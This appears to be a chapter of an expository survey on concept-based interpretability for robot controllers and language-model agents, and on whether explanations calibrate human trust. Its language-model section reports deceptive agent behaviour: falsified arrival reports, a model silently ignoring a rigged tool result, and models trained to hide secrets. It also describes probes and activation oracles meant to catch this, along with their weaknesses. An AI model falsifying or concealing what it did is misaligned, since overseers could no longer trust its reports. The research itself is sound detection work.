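The simplest test is to round the scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studies networks that identify bird species in photographs. It trains one classifier on the graded scores and another on the rounded ones, and treats the difference in accuracy as the information lost by rounding. The test would be revealing for the robot because rounding makes w equal to 0 whether or not a cyclist is alongside.

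*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a network's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts, and counts any surplus as leakage. In the dry-ground scenes, the true concepts are the same with and without the cyclist, so they allow at best 50% correct decisions. The leaky scores allow 100%, a surplus of 50 percentage points. A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a network could use leaked information and still make enough other mistakes to stay within the limit.

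*Measuring What Matters* (2026) warns that a model can score low on leakage without deciding through its concepts. On its measure of task leakage, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and the worst of four designs scored 0.1084. The lowest score was 0.0017, but only because that model predicts its answer from the image and not from the concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

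These tests were designed for image classifiers, but they would suit CW-Net. The engineer could round its concept scores, retrain R′ and check whether the driving gets worse. She could also train a second wrapper with the concept labels shuffled among scenes. If this wrapper also drives nearly as well as the original planner, good driving is no evidence that the car decides by the concepts on the display.

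### Removing leakage or controlling it

Rounding prevents graded scores from leaking in normal use as well as in tests. Almudévar and colleagues propose a gentler method. They add a training term that pulls scores towards +3 for images with the concept and −3 for images without it. They also add random noise to the scores, which hides small differences. If we convert the robot's w to a similar scale by taking log-odds, 0.1 becomes −2.2 and 0.2 becomes −1.4. The gap that reveals the cyclist is then smaller than the typical noise.

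But without leakage the robot would hit the cyclist, since the leak was the only reason it braked. Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage for roughly this reason. He argues that the list of concepts is almost never complete in practice, and that a network restricted to an incomplete list has to ignore things that matter.

His main comparison uses the same bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. A network that predicted the species from those concepts alone was right 47.6% of the time, while one that also had 500 unnamed activations was right 73.3% of the time. The two networks recognised the concepts about equally well.

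Earlier networks with unnamed activations often ignored corrections to their concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga's training repeatedly sets the concepts to their true values and penalises answers that are still wrong. The unnamed activations then have to supply what the concepts lack. A network trained this way responded well to corrections. He also compared its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species with those of the network without leakage. On average, 4.3 matched, nearly as many as the 4.5 that matched between two training runs of the network without leakage. When the extra penalty was left out, only 2.0 matched.

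Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that both networks use concepts in much the same way, and struggles to see a reason to prefer the less accurate one. The weights do suggest that the named concepts keep their usual roles. But the networks differ in accuracy by almost 26 percentage points, so the unnamed activations probably determined whether the answer was right for about a quarter of the photographs. A list of concepts would leave out a decisive part of the reason for those answers. He also accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts that fail in new conditions, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general. It still matters to an operator who relies on the explanations, because an unnamed shortcut won't appear on her display.

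Another advantage of his design for the robot is that it keeps unnamed information separate. Suppose the robot computes its preference for braking by adding −1.5 from the named concepts and 2.0 from unnamed activations. The total is 0.5, so it brakes. The display can then show that the named concepts favoured steering and that the unnamed activations changed the decision. That is less satisfying than "cyclist alongside", but more useful than a list that looks complete but omits the cyclist. It also shows the engineer which scenes to study when she looks for a missing concept.

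### Choosing concepts that separate decisions

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose concepts by how much worse a controller performs without them. A controller that sees only yes-or-no concepts must treat two situations alike if all their concepts match. This hurts performance most when the two situations require different actions.

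For two situations s and s′ with the same concepts, they compute the largest gap between the values of any action, |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|. If steering round a pedestrian is worth −2.1 when the robot is alone and −50 when a cyclist is alongside, the gap is 47.9. Let ε be the largest such gap over all pairs of situations that the concepts fail to separate. The expected reward lost by using the concepts is then at most

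2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values future rewards. With a common value of 0.99, this is 20,000 times ε, so the limit says little about the actual loss unless ε is tiny. It is more useful for comparing sets of concepts. "Cyclist alongside" would separate the robot's two situations and remove their gap, while "bakery on the left" probably would not.

Raman and colleagues' algorithm searches a list of candidate concepts for the set that leaves the smallest gaps. They report that it recovered sets experts had chosen by hand and performed as well or better, both in standard test environments and in healthcare tasks. But someone still has to write the list, so the algorithm can't choose a concept that nobody thought to include.

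Reading errors make any set of concepts less useful for telling situations apart. If a concept is true in one situation and false in another, and the classifier is right with probability δ each time, the two readings differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². That is about 90% at an accuracy of 95%, but barely above 50% at an accuracy of 54%, the overall figure in CW-Net's preprint. CW-Net passes on graded scores, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but yes-or-no readings that poor would hardly help a planner tell two scenes apart.

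### Explaining by example

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced an earlier wrapper that avoids concept labels, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net). It forces an agent that has already learned its task to decide by comparing the current situation with prototypes, which are example situations that people have chosen. The robot might brake because the scene resembles a stored one of a child at the kerb. Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net performed no worse than the agents it wrapped.

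Choosing the prototypes takes expert knowledge. In one variant, the network learned them together with its task, but *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes it as performing noticeably worse than the original agents. Vamshi and Yang's method therefore finds the prototypes first. It groups the agent's encoded situations by the action taken, learns one typical point for each action, and replaces each point with the nearest real situation from the agent's experience. It then trains PW-Net with these examples fixed. In preliminary tests on standard control tasks, this matched the performance of PW-Net with prototypes chosen by people.

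Vamshi and Yang consider examples easier for non-experts to understand than concepts, because anyone can follow an analogy. But the viewer still has to guess which feature of the scene mattered, as with saliency maps. The engineer could reduce this guesswork by storing several scenes that all include a child but otherwise have little in common.

### Agents that learn with concepts from the start

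CW-Net and PW-Net both inherit an encoder that was trained without concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead built agents that use concepts from the beginning of training. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), presented in 2024, play Atari video games in three steps:

- An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
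- Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed.
- A decision tree chooses the action by comparing the relations with thresholds.

The agent first learns its task using a small neural network for the last step, and an algorithm then converts that network into the tree. Since the tree itself plays the game, its branches are the actual decision procedure, not a description of another network. The formulas also prevent the kind of leakage in the robot example. The horizontal distance from a skier to a flag is calculated by subtraction, so training can't add other information to the result.

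In the nine games that Delfosse and colleagues tried, SCoBots scored somewhat better than conventional deep networks in five and about as well in the other four. The comparison is not quite even, though, because people helped the SCoBots by removing concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding rewards. In a skiing game, SCoBots reached human scores when given an extra reward for speed and for approaching the flags. Without help, they did worse than random play, and so did the deep networks.

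Their most interesting result comes from Pong. One agent's tree moved its paddle according to the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works well in normal play because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the positions of its paddle and the ball are correlated at above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's performance fell to the level of random play. The deep networks' performance fell to the same level, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they were playing sensibly.

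The concept layers made the shortcut visible and easy to correct, though they did not prevent it. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Removing a concept works in Pong because the agent can win without watching its opponent. The delivery robot's engineer may find it harder to decide what to remove. If the robot brakes for the painted stripes of a crossing instead of the people on it, removing "crossing ahead" would also take away a good reason to slow down.

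SCoBots also start from almost perfect information about objects, because the extractor reads their positions from the game's memory. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss 5% of objects and shifted positions by about three pixels. Agents that kept the neural network in the last step still learned to play comparably well in every game but one. On a street, the robot couldn't read positions from memory, so it would need to learn from camera images what counts as a pedestrian and where each one is. That first step would again be a classifier that makes errors, and if it missed a child, the controller would also lack every distance computed from that child's position.

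## Reading concepts from agents built on language models

Suppose the company that owns the delivery robot also runs a software agent that assigns orders, checks where each robot is and writes to customers. Its controller is a large language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The agent acts by writing either messages to customers or tool calls, which are commands that another program carries out before returning the result as text. The agent sends a customer a message saying that her meal has arrived while the robot is still at a kerb. The engineer wants to know whether the agent misread the tracking data or made up the arrival.

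A language model has activations like any other network, so she can train mapping networks on them. But the model computes new activations in every layer for each token it reads or writes, so she has to choose which tokens' activations to use as well as which layers'.

### Probes for false reports

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, tests linear probes on cases of this kind, with separate probes to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation. On runs by agents based on Google's Gemini, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

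Even with a high AUROC, the share of cases a probe catches depends on the threshold. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns (single steps of a run), the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Detecting all three behaviours together was harder, with an AUROC of 0.943 and 35.9% of cases caught at the 2% threshold.

Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that works through long tasks. If false alarms on different turns are independent, a 50-turn run without falsification has at least one with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 1% limit lowers this to about 40%, but the probe then misses four out of five runs with falsification.

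The researchers replayed Gemini's runs through another language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's layer 27 rather than Gemini's own activations. The result shows that falsification can be detected in the activations of a second model that processes the record of a run. It is only indirect evidence about what Gemini computed while writing the false statement. Such a probe might alert the delivery company to the false message, but the engineer would need the agent's own activations to find out whether the agent misread the data or invented the arrival.

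*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses linear probes to detect errors in tool calls. Probes on the middle layers also worked on types of error that were absent from their training data, which suggests that the probes respond to something more general than the surface features of particular mistakes.

### Training a decoder to answer in words

Each new concept needs a new probe and new labels, and an engineer looking into a strange message may not know which concept to look for. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. One such decoder can handle many concepts, and it is still a mapping network because it reads the main network without changing it.

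LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, uses triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the activation comes from the main model while it processes a "control prompt" that gives it an attribute. If the prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, the researchers already know the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?", so nobody has to interpret the activation to label it. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

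Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Their oracles start as copies of the main model and learn three tasks:

- answering LatentQA's questions about the instructions the main model received
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations they receive

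Any text can supply examples for the last task, so it needs no labels.

The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each activation. At the placeholder, the researchers add the main model's activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h, after scaling v to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then h has length 5, the scaled v is (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9). The oracle then writes its answer as it would for any other prompt.

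To check the oracle's answers, Karvonen and colleagues needed facts that were inside a model but not in its input. They used models that other researchers had retrained to conceal information. In one set of 20, each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the corresponding figures were 59% and 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every alternative on three of the four tasks.

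An operator could not rely on an oracle that is right 21% of the time, but much of the information behind its correct answers must have come from the activations. The secret word was not in the prompt, and the oracle was a copy of the model from before the retraining, so its weights held no information about which word each retrained model was hiding.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and, because they were not trained to express doubt, answer even when they have little information. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to LatentQA. The activations often may not contain the answers to its questions, so training on them rewards guessing. To create replacement questions, they have a language model split a record of the main model's reasoning in two. It then writes a question about the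 second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. Their full set of changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and the new questions contributed the largest single gain.

Repeating a question also gives some idea of how far to trust the answer. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each secret word and kept an answer only when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met the threshold.

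### Concept lists and rebuilt activations

An oracle gives an answer without showing what in the activations led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a short list of concepts between the activations and the answer. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 learned concepts and passes only the 16 highest-scoring ones to the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

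Both parts first learn to predict how web texts continue from the main model's activations. The decoder is then trained on questions about what the main model assumes about its user. On questions about age and gender, which this training left out, it eventually did about as well as a LatentQA decoder with access to all the activations.

The engineer can check an answer against the list of active concepts. When the main model refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. Concepts related to liability were indeed active. However, the concepts' descriptions come from another program and can be obscure. In one example with a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

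Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train language models to describe activations without being asked questions. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², so it rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Before this step, the researchers train both models on summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions readable. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

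In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate method that traces influences through the network also detected the early calculation and showed that it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

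The reconstructor also lets researchers intervene by editing words. In another experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with random changes of the same kind. The edit did not include the word "odd", so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the setting was artificial, and the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

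Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that these descriptions improved on all their tests early in training, but that long training could make them worse on some. Their extensions draw on several layers and tokens and reduce false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead change what training rewards. Their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description rather than a single best guess, which slowed the growth of invented claims during training.

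### When the answer comes from somewhere else

Suppose the engineer asks a decoder why the agent announced the arrival, and it answers that the agent assumed the delivery was on schedule. This may be correct, but the decoder might also have recovered the words "on schedule" from the activations and made up a plausible explanation, or drawn on training data in which late deliveries are a common problem. A small mapping network can also compute a concept itself instead of reading it from the agent, but it can't draw on a language model's general knowledge or produce a convincing sentence when the activations contain no answer.

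The simplest check is to give a language model the text without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did this with questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 as both main model and decoder, a LatentQA decoder answered 64% correctly on average, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that had only the text. With another model, Ministral, the scores were 68% from the text alone and 61% from the decoder. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's on most of the tasks. Good scores on such questions don't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the input.

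To separate the main model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues taught a main model made-up facts about invented people. Decoders without those facts got every question wrong. They then reversed the arrangement, so that the decoder knew the facts and the main model did not. A faithful decoder should have found nothing about these people in the main model, but the LatentQA decoder gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

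Karvonen and colleagues later ran a similar test with their oracles, using invented people with ordinary attributes assigned at random. The oracles for openly available models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Broader training seems to help decoders extract knowledge that only the main model has, though not reliably.

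Another test keeps the words the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model problems such as finding the dimensions of a swimming pool, sometimes leaving out a necessary measurement. They picked out phrases that occurred in the model's reasoning in both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and asked an oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It also answered that information was missing in 59% of cases where nothing was missing. The activations at those phrases may have carried little about the missing measurement, or the oracle may have failed to read what was there. A probe trained on the activations could help to establish which.

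The same researchers also weakly pushed a model's activations towards pirate speech. The text barely changed, and a language model that read it found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the shift.

Autoencoders need a different test because they describe activations without being asked a question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether true descriptions fit an activation better than alternatives do. The true description fit better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four false claims, the true one fit better only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description can therefore contain enough detail to identify an activation and still be wrong about the point that matters to the engineer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading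 descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, because those are more often true.

### Concepts in robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many start from a language model that already handles images. In early versions, developers divided each range of movement into steps and gave each step its own token, so the policy moved the robot by predicting tokens.

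Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, use this link with language to find concepts without labelled images. Part of each layer in such a model produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The vectors stay the same after training, while the activations a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the input. The researchers compared each vector with the vectors for the tokens in the policy's vocabulary. A vector that lies closest to words such as "fast" and "quick" may be related to speed. The researchers grouped vectors with similar meanings. They then set the activations of a chosen group to new values while the robot was working.

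They tested this on two openly available policies, OpenVLA in simulation and π₀ on a physical robot arm. Changing groups related to speed or direction altered the robot's movements accordingly, without retraining. So the part of the policy that selects actions retains some of the vocabulary's meaning. Speed and direction are easy to test because anyone can measure them from the arm's path. Whether the policy stops for a person is harder to check, since it depends on what the policy detects as well as how it moves.

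A fixed change to the activations may help at one stage of a task and cause errors at the next. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore trains a second controller to adjust them from moment to moment, rewarding it for both expressing the concept and completing the task. In one example, the unmodified policy kept the arm too low and failed to place a mug correctly.

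Other researchers read concepts from robot policies with probes. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trains probes on each of OpenVLA's 33 hidden layers, each of which has 4,096 activations per token. The concepts are logical statements like those in an ontology. Of these, 224 describe objects, such as whether one is on top of another, and 12 describe the robot's actions, such as whether it has grasped an object or should move towards it.

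Readable concepts don't guarantee correct behaviour here either. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes recovered the link between instructions and the scene with over 99% accuracy, but the study traces errors to the later pathway that produces actions.

### Long tasks, intent and missing labels

A sudden stop in front of a child involves a few images, but an agent that handles deliveries all evening may produce tens of thousands of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token record would take five million tokens. They consider this impractical for longer records. Reading a sample of tokens takes less computation but can miss the important moment. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a record, 50 randomly chosen tokens will miss it about 60% of the time.

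Some of the concepts are also much vaguer than "pedestrian ahead". People can check the footage to see whether a pedestrian was there, but whether the agent lied about the meal depends on what it represented as true when it wrote the message. It could have written the same false sentence by mistake. The labels in *AgentDecept* come from judgements about the agents' behaviour, so a probe trained on them learns to agree with the judge, even where the judge takes a mistake for a lie.

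When a decoder answers in words, phrasing can affect the results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering decoders, simple rewording shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle mostly answered "No" when asked whether a model was flattering its user, and scored no better than chance. The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results, because the order can affect the answer.

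Nobody can look up the correct answer to that question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. They compared tests with ordinary use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. Descriptions that mentioned a test became more or less common as expected, even where the model wrote nothing about being tested. This supports using the readings to compare conditions, but they aren't probabilities, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model took one situation in five for a test. On one test, the readings mentioned being tested less often than the model's own text did, partly because the sampled tokens mostly missed the passages where the model wrote about it.

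The engineer could get more reliable labels by training a copy of the agent to invent arrivals, as researchers did with the secret words, because she would then know which reports the copy had been trained to invent. But Karvonen and colleagues note that such narrow retraining changes a model in far simpler ways than ordinary training does, so a decoder that detects the copy's invented reports might miss those of the original agent.

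## Whether concept explanations justify trust

A person who supervises the delivery robot through its camera can either let it drive or take over herself. An explanation justifies her trust only if it helps her make that choice well.

### What calibrated trust means

Trust is calibrated when a person relies on an agent where it behaves well and takes over where it does not. Calibrated trust can be confused with liking, confidence or compliance, which a questionnaire can measure more easily. An operator may come to like the display of concepts because it is clear, feel more confident that the robot drives well, and approve every manoeuvre it proposes, while her decisions about when to take over get worse.

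Suppose the robot meets people on the pavement 1,000 times and behaves well in 980 of them. Without a display, the operator takes over in 12 of the 20 bad encounters and needlessly in 50 of the good ones. With a display, she takes over only when it does not show "pedestrian ahead", which happens in 8 of the bad encounters and none of the good ones.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
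| Needless takeovers | 50 of 980 | 0 of 980 |
| Takeovers when the robot behaves badly | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions overall | 94.2% | 98.8% |

With the display, the operator lets 12 dangerous encounters run their course instead of 8, even though the overall figure clearly improves and she would probably report that she trusts the robot more. If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a needless takeover, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 850 needless takeovers to 1,200. Researchers who want to measure calibrated trust therefore have to include bad behaviour in their experiments and report separately how people responded to it. Bad behaviour is rare in this example, so 100 randomly chosen encounters would contain only about two cases.

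### From an accurate reading to better reliance

The last step in the argument from readable concepts to trust is that a person relies on the agent more wisely. This step combines two premises, so the table lists them separately, along with the evidence needed for each of the five premises.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The readings are accurate where the agent works | Tests on new streets and in bad weather, with rare concepts at their real frequency |
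| The controller represents the concept | Comparisons with untrained copies, using simple mapping networks |
| The agent acts on the concept | Interventions on the activations, or a concept layer on the path to the decision |
| The explanation helps people predict the agent | Experiments in which people predict its behaviour, including its failures |
| Better predictions lead to better reliance | Experiments in which people can take over, with good and bad behaviour reported separately |

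Engineers can test the readings, the representation and its use without involving an operator. The remaining premises are about people, so measuring the network cannot establish them. An operator who correctly predicts a failure may still react too late, or may assume that somebody else will deal with it.

A good explanation need not increase trust. If it exposes a serious fault in the controller, it should make people rely on the controller less.

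### Three stops on a test track

The most relevant tests on a real vehicle used CW-Net, the planner that uses named concepts to choose its path. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), the preprint of the later *Nature* study, reports three cases in which the car stopped and the safety driver misunderstood why.

In one case, the car stopped near parked cars. For this test, the team ran the concept classifier in parallel with the planner instead of making the planner base its decisions on the classifier's scores. The explanation was therefore no better founded than a reading from an ordinary mapping network. It might have been correct, but the design did not guarantee this, so Tomov's description of CW-Net's explanations as "causally faithful" doesn't apply to this one.

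In another, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car stopped again. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data.

Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's belief, which implied that the car would now carry on. The display implied that it would stop again, and it did. This supports the claim that the explanation can improve predictions, at least for this fault. The source of the imaginary vehicle is less clear. When a car decides through concept scores, a false score can cause braking, and the error may lie in the planner's original encoder or in the concept classifier the team added. False reports were common in the preprint. An engineer could drive the car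 past the same spot with the original planner. If it stopped there too, the fault would probably be in the encoder, which both planners share.

In the most instructive test, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver took this as a sign that it was responding properly. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. According to Tomov, the driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been ignoring the cyclist and that a separate backup system had been braking. MIT News adds that the planner's chosen path would have led to a collision.

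In this case the explanation was not reassuring, even though the car's behaviour was. Someone who judged the car only by its stops would have wrongly concluded that the planner handled cyclists well, and more successful stops would have made them more confident in that conclusion.

It also matters whether the driver is trusting the whole car or the planner. A passenger cares about the car, which did stop every time, whereas an engineer also cares about the planner. The planner's fault still makes the car less safe because it removes a layer of protection. Suppose a working planner fails to avoid one cyclist in 100, and the backup fails in one in 100 of those cases. The car then hits one cyclist in 10,000. If the planner ignores cyclists and always steers towards them, only the backup can prevent a collision, and the car hits one in 100. A driver could watch many successful stops without noticing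 the difference.

The driver's extra caution is a change in behaviour, which is closer to calibrated trust than any questionnaire answer. However, it was observed in a single demonstration on a private track with an experienced safety driver. The demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary drivers would notice a low score, or whether they would also become cautious when a low score meant nothing.

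### What a silent concept means

When the "close to cyclist" score stays low beside a real cyclist, the planner may not represent the cyclist at all, or it may represent the cyclist in activity that the concept classifier fails to read. The display looks the same in both cases, so a user can't tell which has happened from the display alone.

How much the driver should infer from the lack of a report depends on how often the classifier misses concepts that the planner represents. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the planner represents the cyclist. If it does, the classifier reports the cyclist 77% of the time, and if it doesn't, the classifier reports nothing. The probability that the planner represents the cyclist and the classifier reports nothing is then 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.207, and the probability that the planner doesn't represent the cyclist and the classifier reports nothing is 0.1 ×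 1 = 0.1. After seeing no report, the engineer should still be 0.207 / 0.307, or about 67%, sure that the planner represents the cyclist. If the classifier could never detect cyclists, she would get no report either way and should stay at 90%.

Kenny and colleagues report that CW-Net's cyclist classifier had a precision of 0.00 on held-out data, so almost none of its cyclist detections were correct. Precision alone does not show how many real cyclists the classifier missed, because false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when cyclists are rare. But a precision this low gives little reason to treat the classifier's low score on the track as a reliable sign of anything.

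The poor figure may have been a clue to the fault. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter's account of the *Nature* study, explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. A classifier cannot find information in a planner's activations if the planner never received it. But too few examples of cyclists in the training data could have produced the same poor result, even if the planner handled cyclists well.

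So the low score raised a suspicion, but to confirm it the team had to know what information the planner received and which system had applied the brakes. An engineer without that information could replay the scene with and without the cyclist and compare how the planner ranks the possible paths. If removing the cyclist changes the ranking, the planner uses information about the cyclist that the classifier missed. If the ranking never changes, in this scene or others like it, the planner probably ignores cyclists.

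When a car makes its decisions through CW-Net's concepts, a missed cyclist is dangerous no matter where the error arose. If the concept classifier only runs alongside an unmodified planner, as in the parked-car test, a weak classifier could make the driver distrust a planner that detects cyclists well. Displays should therefore mark or omit any concept that failed its held-out test, so that nobody mistakes a classifier error for a planner error.

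### What the online studies measured

Three incidents with a safety driver can't show whether explanations help people in general, so Kenny and colleagues presented the incidents to 120 people online and measured how strongly the participants agreed with the driver's mistaken belief. Mean agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

That is a large difference, and giving up a wrong belief has some value, but a person can do so without acquiring a correct one. Someone who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on the display has an obvious reason to stop blaming the cone. She may still not know whether the car will stop at the next cone, or on the next empty stretch of road. The study did not measure predictions of that kind or give participants a car to supervise.

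A more worrying result in the preprint comes from a fourth case, which Kenny and colleagues omitted from the main comparison. The concept on the display did not cause the car's behaviour, yet it still shifted people's answers. This suggests that participants were persuaded by having an explanation, whether or not it was the right one. In the other cases, the explanation happened to point away from the driver's error, so persuasion and understanding would have produced the same scores.

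To separate persuasion from justified trust, researchers would have to show some participants true explanations and others false ones for the same stops. If both groups' beliefs move equally far, the explanations are persuasive but do not help people tell a good reason from a bad one.

The *Nature* version also tests people's predictions. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. A separate study of situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening around the car and what will happen next, analysed answers from 99 people who passed attention checks. This second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that explanations improved predictions in both studies, including predictions about surprising events in the larger one.

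The comparison with speed and steering rules out the simple explanation that people do better whenever they have something extra to look at. A display of the planned path would be a more demanding comparison. In the cyclist test, a line straight through the cyclist would have been at least as alarming as a low score, and easier to understand. If drivers predict equally well from the path alone, concepts may be more useful to engineers repairing the planner than to people supervising it.

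The larger study used traffic scenes recorded while a person drove a car on public roads in Las Vegas. Participants watched real traffic but did not have to decide whether to take control from an autonomous car. The studies support the premise that explanations help people predict the planner in the situations tested. They do not establish that people rely on the planner more wisely, and The Rundown notes that nobody has shown a reduction in crashes.

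### Better predictions without more trust in StarCraft II

An earlier experiment measured prediction and trust in the same people, and the two did not change together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used rewards to train an agent to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack.

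To explain these actions, the researchers drew a graph of causes and effects among nine quantities in the game. Barracks and supply depots, for example, affect how many soldiers the player can train, and soldiers affect how many enemy units and buildings the player destroys. People supplied the arrows in the graph, and a program learned from the agent's experience how strong each effect was.

The graph can be used to explain why the agent took one action instead of another. To explain why it built a supply depot and not barracks, for example, the program looks for the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. The agent has one supply depot, and the model estimates that barracks would be better if it had three. The program connects this difference to the goal, so the explanation is that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, in order to destroy more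 enemy units and buildings.

The study had 120 participants, divided evenly among four conditions. They watched five clips of the agent playing. In every condition except the one without explanations, they could also ask why the agent had or had not done something. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned none.

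| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Shorter causal explanation | 10.90 |

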